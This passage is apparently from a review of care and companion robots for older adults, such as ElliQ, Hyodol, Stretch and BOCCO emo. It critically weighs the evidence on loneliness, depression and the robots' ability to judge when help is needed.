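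*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) outlines how the robot starts a conversation. Its algorithm uses the user's past behaviour, the feeling in their words, their reactions to earlier suggestions and the time of day to decide whether to suggest something, such as a game, music or a breathing exercise. The company behind ElliQ adjusted how often the robot speaks after testing it with about 200 people.

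Some of this speech needs no inference. A reminder to take medicine at a set time is a scheduled prompt, and the robot only has to detect a person to speak when someone walks in. A suggestion to stretch is harder to classify. The software may have inferred that the user is free and likes to stretch in the morning, or stretching may be next on a list. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how often each happens.

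Even by the company's own description, ElliQ's software mainly infers what a user enjoys and whether they are free to talk. Nothing in the description suggests that it attempts the different problem of working out what someone is trying to do at a kitchen cupboard.

ElliQ can respond to what people tell it about their health. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports an example from Dor Skuler, chief executive of the robot's maker. A woman repeatedly told ElliQ that she felt unwell, and it asked if it could tell her contact person. She went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary tract infection that had become sepsis. A timer could not have responded this way, but the woman had already said she felt ill, which is much stronger evidence of illness than a count of bathroom visits. One success also can't show how often the robot raises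 a false alarm or misses an illness.

### The claim of a 95 per cent fall in loneliness

ElliQ users in New York's programme averaged 33.6 interactions a day, according to Fortune (2023). That figure doesn't separate interactions the users began from those the robot began, or welcome interactions from unwelcome ones.

The best-known claim about ElliQ is that it reduces loneliness by 95 per cent. It comes from a joint press release by New York State's Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023). The pilot had more than 800 participants, according to ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), but Broadbent and colleagues report that the 95 per cent figure rests on 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. The figure therefore leaves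 out anyone who gave up in the first month, and there was no control group of similar people without a robot.

It is also unclear what fell by 95 per cent. If average loneliness had fallen that much, it would have almost disappeared. More likely, 95 per cent of these users said they felt less lonely, which could be true even if each felt only slightly better. Small repeated the claim in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* as recently as February 2026.

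A larger survey in Broadbent and colleagues' paper gives a lower figure. Of the 278 users the company approached, 173 answered, and 80 per cent of those agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. If none of the other 105 felt less lonely, the share among all 278 would be about half. ElliQ itself asked the questions, which may have made some people reluctant to criticise it. Skuler is also one of the paper's authors, and Broadbent told The Robot Report that the company had primarily run the study.

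Broadbent and colleagues write that some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ prompted them several times a day, and that the robot best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he likes its company but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. Such requests are useful evidence about the timing of its prompts, and counting them would be a better way to assess the robot's judgement than counting interactions.

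Broadbent and colleagues called for randomised trials in 2024. More independent evidence may come from Texas. UTMB's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) reports that a university initiative there is bringing experts together to evaluate home technology for older people.

### Hyodol's reminders and check-ins

Hyodol is a soft doll that plays the part of a grandchild. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024) reports that more than 10,000 low-income older people living alone in South Korea had received one by 2024. The version in the study had over 10,000 recorded lines. It reminded people to get up, eat, take their medicine and exercise, and played the Bible or Buddhist scripture half an hour before their preset bedtime.

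These prompts are scheduled, but the robot doll checks whether people have followed some of them. Yoo, Park and colleagues explain in *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (2024) that it asks people to hold its hand after they have taken their medicine. This gives carers a record, though someone could hold its hand without having taken the medicine.

Newer versions of Hyodol use a language model for open conversation. At two scheduled times each day, the robot also asks about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medication. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how it shares the answers with relatives and welfare centres through an app. The robot leaves much of the understanding to these people, so if a woman says that she hasn't eaten, a relative or a social worker can find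 out why.

Jung and colleagues followed 278 users, with an average age of 81, for about six months. The users' average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80.

These changes are real, but the robot may not have caused them. The study had no control group, and people started getting home-care services when they got the robot. The first survey was also done between December and March and the second between July and November, so some people may have felt better because winter was over.

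The 14 users whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not improve significantly. Their scores fell by 1.2 points on one depression scale and rose by 1.7 on another. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that the robot doesn't help such users.

People who started more free conversations with Hyodol improved more. Talking may have lifted their mood, or people whose mood was improving may have felt more like talking.

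### Inferring depression from conversations with a robot

A later Hyodol study does involve inference. In Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, the researchers tried to work out from the robot's records who was depressed. The method had four steps:

1. The robot asked its daily questions, and software turned the spoken answers into text.
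2. A language model classified each answer as positive, neutral or negative.
3. A statistical model combined the share of positive answers with how often the person chatted, patted or tapped the robot, ate meals and did quizzes, and with their level of education.
4. If the estimated risk passed a threshold, the model flagged the person.

The researchers trained the model on 170 users and tested it on 45 others, using a psychiatrist's diagnosis as the standard for depression. It flagged 9 of the 10 people who were depressed and 28 of the 35 who were not.

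The detection rate of 90 per cent is therefore misleading. The model flagged 37 people, and 9 of them, or 24 per cent, were depressed. But 22 per cent of the whole group were depressed, so a welfare centre that chose 37 people at random could expect to find almost as many.

Some of the people the model wrongly flagged had milder symptoms or other problems, and a visit might have helped them. The researchers suggest that their threshold was too lenient and describe the results as preliminary. The robot does not yet use the model. For now, Hyodol's records are more useful for telling a social worker what someone said that morning than for inferring a condition nobody has mentioned.

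### Keeping the robot and returning it

Novelty explains some of the early enthusiasm for companion robots. Yoo and colleagues analysed logs from 64 people who used an older version of Hyodol between 2017 and 2019. Use fell steadily over the first 60 days in all the groups they identified. For 49 of the 64, use of songs, quizzes and other content dropped sharply after five days.

Lee, Yun and Park gave the robot to 41 older Korean Americans. Six returned it within a week and another 11 after four months, although they could have kept it for free. Some found its requests bothersome. Those who kept it rated it much higher for warmth and competence than the others did. The two groups found it about equally easy to use, so simpler controls would probably not have persuaded many more people to keep it.

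Frequent use doesn't always mean that a robot is helping. Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, analysed 13,403 pieces of conversation between a version of Hyodol with a language model and 12 people chosen because they talked to it regularly. Over eight months, some of the four older adults became slightly less lonely, while several middle-aged men who talked to it a great deal stayed as lonely or became lonelier. Participants wanted the robot to remember earlier conversations and important events in their lives, and they wanted to control how often it spoke to them.

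Elsewhere, people have to speak first. About 30 per cent of the 22,000 older residents around one road in Tianjin, China, have a desktop robot that uses a language model from Baidu, according to China Daily's *Large AI models, terminals transform eldercare* (2026). In the newspaper's example, a 76-year-old man orders his lunch by asking the robot. This may be very useful to him, but it doesn't require the robot to notice that he is hungry.

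### Eighteen months with a robot in Japan

Studies of companion robots often leave out people with cognitive impairment, but Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *Case report*, followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or psychosis that began late in life. Each lived alone and had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp, for 18 months.

Four of the five wanted to keep it. They valued simple things such as greetings, the date and the weather. The fifth declined because the conversations were too repetitive. Relatives and users also complained of slow or irrelevant replies, and some worried about the camera and the voice recognition.

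All five women scored lower for loneliness at the end than at the start, by between 2 and 12 points on a scale from 20 to 80. But the scores went up and down in between, and three of the women scored higher for depression at the end. Nagata and colleagues conclude that there was no consistent psychological benefit. One woman's kidney disease got worse, and another began to see more of her family, so we can't tell from the scores what effect the robot had.

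Vulnerable people can misinterpret a robot's faults or changes in its behaviour. One woman had delusions about an animal that persecuted her, and when the robot replied badly or fell silent, she sometimes believed that the animal had interfered with it. Another became confused when the researchers replaced her robot with an identical-looking one, because its count of the days since it was first switched on had restarted. Someone who knows the person has to be available, because a robot can't correct confusion that it can't recognise.

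### Medication reminders that could not answer questions

*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of research with smart speakers. In the earlier studies, 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and their caregiver, had a Google Home speaker for ten weeks. The studies covered 9,328 interactions and 26 interviews.

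All those interactions began with a command from the user, or with a reminder or alarm the user had set. The speaker had no lasting memory of the people it talked to. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, it replied that it didn't know how to help. Carers often set up reminders because the person with impairment found it hard to remember the fixed commands.

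The researchers at first treated a high number of interactions as a success, but interviews showed that some of the heaviest users were unhappy. They were repeating commands that had failed, and the log counted each attempt as another interaction.

Seven of the pairs also tried a medication reminder system for 20 weeks. It reminded people to take their medicine, checked whether they had and encouraged them if they hadn't. About 38 per cent of all user interactions arose from misunderstandings. People asked why the reminder had come, repeated themselves or explained that their routine had changed, but the system could not use what they told it.

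One question that came up was "Are you sure I have not taken it?" The evidence was often in the home, in a pillbox, on a calendar or in something a carer had said that morning, but the smart speaker had no access to it. Its clock was enough to issue a reminder but not to answer the question.

A current language model would handle this conversation much better. It could understand that the user's doctor had changed her dose and remember it the next day. But without a record of the pillbox, it couldn't determine whether she had taken the tablet, and a fluent answer might give the impression that it could.

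### Robin, and the timing of a check-in

Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing Robin, a language-model assistant that runs on Amazon's Alexa speakers. The users live independently in apartments within an assisted living community. Unlike the earlier participants, they were not chosen for having mild cognitive impairment.

Robin receives the community's activity timetable and a profile of each resident's hobbies and preferences. Twice a day, at times the resident has picked, it starts a conversation that can include the weather, reminders and events they might enjoy. If a resident likes music and there is a concert at three, Robin can mention it without being asked.

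The older person chooses when check-ins happen, so only their content can depend on some understanding of her. The context that Zubatiy and colleagues list wouldn't show whether she is asleep, has a visitor or has gone out. Letting her choose the times avoids some bad interruptions and leaves her in control. It also means that stopping at a cupboard at eight in the evening won't prompt Robin to speak.

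The study is at an early stage and has no results on health or loneliness, but it has already shown that personal details don't guarantee a good conversation. After discussing a book with Robin, a former English teacher compared the AI to a student who had read only a study guide.

### Feeling understood by ARC

People can feel that an assistant knows them even when it says much the same thing to everyone. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested this with ARC, a voice agent that leads people through short sessions on mood, memory, exercise, social life and memories of the past. Eighty adults aged 65 to 80 completed 473 sessions over three days. The participants started the sessions themselves, so the study tests how well a model uses information about a person, not how well it judges when to speak.

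Each participant first answered questions about their health, mood, memory and habits. One language model turned the answers into a profile, and another talked with the participant, using the profile and summaries of relevant earlier sessions. The researchers then used a program that scores similarity in meaning to compare ARC's replies with the participant's own notes on the session's topic, the same participant's notes on other topics, and other people's notes on the session's topic.

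ARC's replies were much closer to notes on the right topic than to notes on other topics (by 1.81 standard deviations), but only very slightly closer to the person's own notes than to other people's (by 0.08). In a session on memory, then, ARC talked about memory much as it would have with anybody. Yet participants gave it between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for tailoring the conversation to their health, preferences and abilities.

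The similarity score may miss some good personalisation. An assistant that mentions a woman's bad knee once, at the right moment, has used the information well, but one sentence barely changes an average over the whole session. The score also can't detect a slower pace or a gentler tone. Even so, the gap between the logs and the ratings is a reason for caution when users of any assistant report that it understands them.

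Viranda and colleagues also checked whether ARC kept to the intended programme. Each session had required parts, such as finding out why a person wanted to be more active and agreeing on a plan. ARC covered over 90 per cent of the required content in its check-ins on mood and memory, but only 59 per cent in the sessions on social life and 54 per cent in those on exercise. It strayed from the programme in about 10 per cent of its turns, so omissions were the larger problem. The conversations were coherent, and a user who had never seen the programme could not have told that parts were missing.

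Sessions with more personal replies did not differ significantly in how much of the programme they covered. This is mildly reassuring, because personalising replies might require abandoning a proven method. But ARC personalised so little that the result can't show what would happen if it did much more. It also ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may be better at both personalising replies and covering the programme.

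### What usage logs can show

A usage log can show that people still talk to a device after a year, that they ignore it in the mornings or that they gave up after a week. This helps in judging whether someone will tolerate an assistant, but it is poor evidence of whether the assistant understands them, because the same log entry can have opposite meanings.

When a resident doesn't respond to one of Robin's check-ins, she may have heard about the concert and gone to it, or she may have been in the bath. Zubatiy and colleagues conclude that logs alone can't show whether the support succeeded or missed an opportunity. A reply is just as ambiguous, since "yes, I've done that already" and "what a good idea" each count as one response.

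ElliQ's makers say they can gauge a user's trust from how often, how regularly, how deeply and in how many ways the person interacts with it. Frequent interaction may not indicate trust, though, because the Google Home users who kept repeating failed commands would also have interacted often.

There is usually no record of how often unprompted suggestions were apt. Suppose a robot makes ten suggestions a day and, as in the earlier example of a spoken reminder, an apt one does 4 units of good and an unwanted one does 1 unit of harm. The robot does net good if at least three of the ten are apt and net harm if only one is. The user could answer eight of the ten in either case, so a log of answers isn't enough to tell whether the robot helps.

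To find out whether a device understands context well enough to help unasked, researchers would need to take a random sample of its suggestions and record what it had detected, what the older person was doing and whether they were glad of the interruption. Researchers would also have to sample moments when the device stayed silent, to find the needs it missed. The sample would have to be small because being asked each time would be a nuisance, and a carer might have to help judge if the person's memory was poor.

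Given the eight months of conversations with Hyodol, Berlinger (2026) slightly overstates the lack of evidence in *Building a Companion* by writing that long-term datasets on older people's use of AI tools do not yet exist. But those transcripts record what people said to the robot, not whether it spoke at a good moment. The manufacturers are better placed to find out. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* (2023) refers to a "massive amount" of anonymised data, and during ElliQ's early trials the company put cameras in some homes, with the users' consent, to record how they interacted with the robot. Independent reviewers could use recordings like these to judge whether each suggestion came at a good time, but the company did not publish the results of those trials in an academic journal.

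## Robots that move and handle things in care

A tabletop robot can suggest that an older woman drink some water, but it can't bring her a glass. A robot with wheels and an arm might be able to, and it can also go and find her if she doesn't hear it from the next room. If she still gets no water, the robot may be unable to fetch it, it may have no way to detect that she needs it, or the attempt may be too dangerous to allow. A better understanding of her situation would solve only the second problem.

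### A robot in a couple's home

Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes their robot, a Stretch 4, which has wheels, a screen and cameras and sells for nearly $30,000. It spends much of the day at a charging station and comes out several times to prompt Brian to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. For exercise, it asks whether he wants to work out, tells him to answer yes or no, and plays an exercise video if he says yes.

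The robot belongs to a University of New Hampshire pilot with five families, each taking part for about six months, according to Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*. It combines its own cameras with motion and door sensors around the home to work out where people are and what they are doing. Downs (2026), in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, studied two couples who had the robot for at least three months. These three accounts describe the following triggers:

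| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A set time | A reminder, for example to take medicine |
| Brian enters the bathroom | A prompt to wash |
| The temperature rises above 65°F (18°C) | A suggestion that a man go for a walk with his wife |
| A man recovering from a hip fracture tries to get out of bed at night | An alert |
| Someone stands at the microwave for a set number of seconds | The robot drives over and plays a video on how to use it |

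*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (University of New Hampshire, 2026) calls the prompts "need-based". But the triggers in the table are rules people set in advance, so most of the robot's help consists of scheduled prompts. Momotaz Begum, who leads the technical work, told Sanborn that general-purpose AI isn't ready for robots that serve people directly, so the team adapts the system to each household.

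The microwave rule comes closest to inferring a need, because it treats a long pause as a sign of confusion, but the person could also be waiting for soup. Suppose he gets stuck on one visit in five, and pauses long enough to trigger the rule on 90 per cent of those visits and 50 per cent of the others. A long pause would then mean he is stuck only 31 per cent of the time. If a smart plug let the system ignore pauses while the microwave is running, and this cut the 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the figure would rise to 69 per cent. Even 31 per cent may be good enough here, since an unneeded video does little harm.

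The system can detect that the man is getting out of bed, but a Stretch robot can't hold him steady. An earlier version of its arm can lift only 1.5 kilograms.

### When the person doesn't respond

The laboratory explained its approach in more detail for an earlier robot. Gu, Begum and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Software Framework for Dementia-care Robots*, describe what it should do if someone with dementia starts to leave the house late at night:

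1. A sensor on the door detects that it has opened after a set hour, such as nine in the evening.
2. The robot drives between fixed points in the home, looks for a face and checks that it belongs to the right person.
3. It asks the person not to go out.
4. If the person doesn't respond, it plays a recorded video of their carer making the same request.
5. If that fails too, it phones the carer and an emergency contact, such as the police.

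For medication, the robot gives a reminder and calls the carer if the person doesn't respond. Both procedures depend on whether the person responds, so the robot would have to classify a reply such as "I'm only taking the rubbish out" as a response or a refusal. The reply might well be true, since one of the couples Downs studied wanted the man to take out the rubbish by himself. A yes-or-no question avoids some of this difficulty, but it doesn't allow for an answer such as "after lunch".

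A better sensor can make a simple rule much more useful. University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* (2021) describes a planned robot that uses a sensor by the pill bottle to detect whether the bottle has moved. The robot gives a reminder only if it hasn't, repeats it a few times and then alerts a carer elsewhere. A woman who took her tablets early would get no reminder, which reduces the risk of a second dose. The robot could still wrongly skip a reminder if she had only moved the bottle to wipe the shelf.

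Carers supply most of the understanding in these systems. In Gu and colleagues' design, a carer answers mostly yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and software turns the answers into a new plan. Eight family carers tried this after watching students act out the two procedures. If a carer has told the robot that her husband wanders at night, she also has to tell it when that changes.

One man in the home pilot wanted a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive because he felt he could manage without it. The robot could give the reminder safely, but it could not detect that he no longer wanted it.

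### Work saved and work moved elsewhere

Brenda Marquis told O'Brien that the robot had freed her from hours of daily work and that she could now leave Brian at home while she bought groceries. Downs found that both couples made progress towards their goals and that the carers felt less burdened. These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they come from two couples with no comparison group. Downs also concluded that the robot did not perform as well as a human carer, and listed two-way communication and physical abilities among the things to add.

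Neither account shows how much of the benefit requires a robot. Downs suggests that occupational therapists encourage families to use automated reminders on a phone or an Alexa speaker, which cost far less. A robot that comes to the person and plays a video may get more of a response, especially from someone who is hard of hearing. To find out, researchers would have to give some families the same prompts through a speaker.

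Some of the work has also moved to other people. The university says the robot needs no daily maintenance, but Begum described it to Sanborn as a research prototype that graduate students maintain. Downs lists the lack of 24-hour technical support as a limitation. The team plans a larger randomised trial with standard procedures.

### Language models have mostly given robots better conversation

*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that use language models and vision-language models. Most are humanoid or tabletop robots that use the model for conversation, while the software that moves them is largely unchanged. Some also track faces or moods, but mainly to adjust what they say. A few use a model to interpret spoken commands, for example to control a feeding arm.

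According to Qiu and colleagues, even robots that move or give physical help have not been shown to continuously perceive their surroundings, infer a person's state and carry out new physical actions in real time. A robot would need all of these abilities to help the woman at the cupboard without being asked. In some of the studies they reviewed, a hidden human operator performed functions related to the robot's claimed autonomy.

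Even conversation is unreliable. In one study in the review, the system gave a fallback reply to 47 per cent of what people said because its confidence in its interpretation was too low. Qiu and colleagues value this figure because few studies publish one. In another study, in dementia care, a robot was harder for people to use than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet, because they had to say its name to activate it. A robot that spoke first would spare them this effort, if it did so at a good moment.

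*Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest improvements in the review. The researchers put ARI, a humanoid robot on wheels, in the waiting area of a geriatric day hospital in Paris. Sixty-five patients, with an average age of 79, and 32 family members or friends talked to it in three rounds, with different people each time.

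| Round | People | Main changes to the robot | Usability (out of 100) | Acceptability (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | 14 | Older dialogue system | 47.9 | 15.4 |
| September to December 2023 | 43 | Language model, faster face recognition | 57.4 | 20.9 |
| March to May 2024 | 40 | Instructions suited to the hospital, better speech recognition, head movements | 69.3 | 22.5 |

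The usability score comes from ten statements that people agree or disagree with, and it measures how easy and satisfying they find a system to use. It doesn't measure whether the robot understood them or spoke at the right time. The final version came close to 72, the threshold for a marketable product.

The total gain of 21.4 points is unlikely to be chance, but the first round had only 14 people, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 36 points. The language model was added in the second round, when usability rose by 9.5 points, a change small enough to be chance with groups of this size. The larger rise came in the third round, along with better speech recognition and several other improvements. The results are therefore only weak evidence about the language model, which was in any case a small one from 2023.

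### A robot that follows residents around

*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (Liu, Vu and Liu, 2026) describes a wheeled robot, built at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, that can follow a resident, talk and watch for falls. A version of GPT-4o receives a map of the building and what the resident says, and must either choose one of five actions (follow, go to a place, fetch something, alert staff or stop) or ask a question. Software blocks any invalid choice, such as driving off during an emergency.

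Researchers gave a robot nine instructions, ten times each, in a simulated care facility. A trial counted as a success only if the robot chose the right action and completed it. For comparison, they tested a program that responds to keywords.

| Type of instruction | Example | Keyword program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Take me to the restroom." | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Indirect | "I'm thirsty." | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
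| Changed or extended partway | "Wait, I'm too tired. Just stop here." | 14 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All | | 44 of 90 | 84 of 90 |

The language model was clearly better at interpreting hints. But the test included only three indirect instructions, and there were only five possible actions, so "I'm thirsty" had one obvious answer. The ten people who rated the robot were aged 20 to 30.

One of the successes might be dangerous in a real care home. In that test, a resident says they feel dizzy and then asks the robot to fetch their heart medicine. The robot passes if it alerts a nurse and goes to the medication room. Some heart medicines lower blood pressure and can cause dizziness, so another dose could make things worse. A nurse should decide whether the robot fetches the medicine, even though the robot can understand the request and carry it out.

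The robot's unprompted help is mainly for falls. While it follows someone, a vision-language model checks the camera images for a fall or an abnormal posture. If it detects either, the robot stops, alerts staff and asks the person how they are. Following someone gives the camera a much better view than a wall sensor would have, but only of one resident at a time. Liu, Vu and Liu tested the robot's ability to follow people on a 100-metre course, with three people walking at 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second. Many care home residents walk more slowly, often with a frame that could partly block the camera's view.

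### When a person is driving

Someone watching a robot deliver a drink can't easily tell whether a person is controlling it. O'Brien's article includes a photograph of a robot bringing a drink to someone at the University of New Hampshire, but an engineer was operating it. For *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), researchers took an early Stretch robot to a community for older people to explore light tasks such as delivering a cup of water or picking something up from the floor. They drove it with a game controller and typed the words it spoke.

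Remote operation is common in research on dementia too. Begum, Huq and colleagues, in *Collaboration of an assistive robot and older adults with dementia*, observed ten people with dementia making tea with help from a remotely operated robot in a simulated home. The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes three studies of this kind in which an operator watched throughout and started the conversation. These studies are good evidence of what people accept from a robot, but they don't test whether a robot can decide when someone needs help, because the operator made that decision.

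Newer designs are meant to replace the operator's judgement. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that adapts its help with medication to what a person can still do. Its designers tested it with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, so they don't yet know how well it judges the abilities of people with dementia at home.

Remote operation can also help identify why a robot fails. If an operator can fetch the water using only the robot's arm and cameras, the hardware is good enough and the software is the problem. If the operator can't tell from the cameras whether a woman is confused or waiting for soup, better software may not be able to tell from the same images either. In the Stretch study, the researchers had to add three cameras because the robot's own camera wasn't good enough for remote driving.

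A robot with a human operator may also save less labour than it appears to. If one person has to watch one robot all the time, the care home saves travel between rooms but not staff hours. Long-term studies in real care settings are lacking, according to UC Davis Health (2026), which is evaluating a robot called Abi with the care provider Eskaton. Eskaton's chief executive says Abi frees staff for work that only people can do, but the study still has to test the robot's effect on older adults and their carers.

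### Machines that may not be safe to try

Many demonstrations now show humanoid robots doing housework. TMTPost's *机器人养老，离我们不远了* (2026), a Chinese column on robots and old age, describes a company's video in which a two-armed robot on wheels wakes someone, cooks, tidies and cleans a toilet. A promotional video doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed or whether someone was steering it. The column concludes that the industry is still far from building robots that can cope with the disorder of an ordinary home, and that even a well-known Chinese maker's recent model mostly carries out preset tasks.

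O'Brien notes that a walking humanoid could also injure a person with limited mobility if it tripped and fell. It might therefore be unsafe in a narrow kitchen with a frail woman, even if it could tell when she needed lunch and make it well. The makers of Stretch chose a simpler machine, partly because a humanoid shape would raise people's expectations too high.

Simpler machines can already act unasked when a sensor can measure the need directly. China Daily's *AI opens new pathways in eldercare* (2026) describes wheelchairs at a Shanghai trade fair, including one that brakes and steers automatically to avoid obstacles and another that locks when the user stands up. These are product claims without accident figures, but the designs are plausible because a wheelchair can detect a table in its path without inferring why the person is heading towards it.

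### A glass of water

Yang, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Live Life to Your Fullest*, propose using a Stretch 3 to help older people drink enough. This is a design concept, not a test. Ageing weakens the sense of thirst, so a person may need water without feeling thirsty or asking for it. They divide drinking into six steps, and a robot would face different obstacles at each:

| Step | Possible help | Main obstacle |
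|---|---|---|
| Noticing thirst | Keeping track of how much she drinks | Detecting the need, because an empty cup doesn't show who drank the water |
| Remembering to drink | A spoken reminder | Detecting the need, because she may have just had tea |
| Planning and starting | A hint about the next step | Detecting the need, because the robot must work out where she is stuck |
| Getting to the water | Bringing a bottle | Doing the task reliably without an operator |
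| Handling the cup | Holding a bottle with a straw | Safety, because the arm comes close to her face |
| Drinking | Calling a carer if she coughs | Safety, because she could choke |

Yang and colleagues argue that existing robots for physical help usually either do the whole task or leave the person to manage alone. They want a robot to do only what the person can't. If an older woman can walk to the sink for a bottle but forgets to, a reminder is enough, and bringing it to her would take away a short walk that helps keep her mobile. To choose correctly, the robot needs an up-to-date estimate of her memory, strength and balance, all of which can change from day to day.

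They also warn that a robot may interfere with someone's decisions because of assumptions about what she can manage. A woman who is drinking less may have forgotten to drink, or she may be avoiding trips to the bathroom because she is afraid of falling. A robot could keep bringing water to her chair safely and well, but she might need help getting to the bathroom more than she needs another glass.

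## Controlled trials of companion robots and assistants

Many studies of robots in older people's homes, including the main ones on ElliQ and Hyodol, compare the same people before and after they get the device. In *The effect of intervention using an emotional recognition coaching companion robot* (2023), Kim, Yoon and colleagues gave a robot to 186 older South Koreans receiving welfare services because of depression or isolation. After three months, the group's results for depression and cognitive function had improved.

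Results like these can improve even if the robot does nothing. Suppose a woman's loneliness score averages 40 on a scale from 20 to 80 but drifts between 35 and 45 from month to month. If she joins a study of lonely people when her score is 45, it will probably be lower a few months later, an effect called regression to the mean. Her score may also improve because she enjoys the researchers' visits, expects the robot to help, or wants to be polite about it. People who dislike the robot may drop out before the final survey, which leaves their answers out of the results.

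A comparison group shows how much scores change without the device. If researchers assign the robots at random, the two groups should be alike on average, so most of these influences cancel out. Expectation and politeness still affect the comparison, because people know whether they have a robot. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed loneliness programmes of all kinds and rated all 24 randomised trials as having a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and scored their own loneliness.

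### Eight trials with 611 people

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants in all. The trials lasted 2 to 12 weeks and enrolled 24 to 142 people each. Seven measured depression (533 people) and three measured loneliness (190 people).

The table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A negative number means less depression or loneliness with the device. The last column shows the estimated share of the variation between trials that reflects real differences instead of chance.

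| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, all seven trials | −0.25 | −0.48 to −0.02 | 10.7% |
| Depression, cognitive training | −0.40 | −0.62 to −0.19 | 0% |
| Depression, companionship | −0.07 | −0.47 to 0.33 | 0% |
| Loneliness | −0.67 | −2.57 to 1.23 | 89% |

The overall effect on depression is small. The average person with a device scored better than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Most of the benefit seems to come from structured mental exercises, and one of the programmes in the review was a computer application with no robot. The companionship trials showed almost no effect on average, though their interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit.

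The loneliness result is uninformative because the three trials' results varied so much that the interval runs from an enormous benefit to a large harm. The trials also made different comparisons. In a 12-week trial of 50 people with chronic pain, both groups used a voice assistant twice a day, and only the routines differed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes this trial in more detail. Another trial gave its comparison group no device.

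Gou and colleagues judged most of the eight trials to have a low risk of bias and one a high risk. They rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for depression and low for loneliness. Bergsträsser and colleagues judged the risk of bias in similar trials more strictly, which seems more reasonable for loneliness because people report it themselves.

Hardly any of these systems had to understand the person using them. Three trials used PARO, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound, and others used mental exercises or voice routines. Going by the review's descriptions, only one of the eight systems, a Pepper robot in care homes, clearly learned an individual's preferences. The review doesn't describe any of them as inferring that someone needed help at a particular moment, so the pooled effects provide almost no evidence about proactive assistance.

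### Human replies through a robot in Tokyo

A Japanese trial outside this group of eight did find less loneliness. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited people in and around Tokyo who lived alone, felt lonely and had no cognitive impairment. A computer randomly assigned 36 of them to have a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks and 37 to have no device. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 were women.

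When a participant spoke to the robot, a trained operator received the message and wrote a reply for the robot to read out. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and relatives could send messages too. The robot's reminders about medicine, meals and appointments, its quizzes, and its morning and evening greetings were all programmed in advance. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day with the robot.

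Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the comparison group on the 20-to-80 scale, a difference of 3.1 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 5.9). Without a comparison group, the robot's effect would have appeared to be the full 3.7 points. Wellbeing improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group on a 25-point scale, while depression and the amount of contact with other people did not change significantly.

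This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit. Murayama and Takase planned the trial assuming that a difference of 7 points would be meaningful, and the whole interval lies below that. Staff from a company that provided the service also handed out the questionnaires when they set up and collected the robot, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

The researchers expect the findings to apply to automated robots as well. That is doubtful, because participants in the robot group could talk to a human operator at any hour. The trial can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the operators, who supplied any understanding in the conversations.

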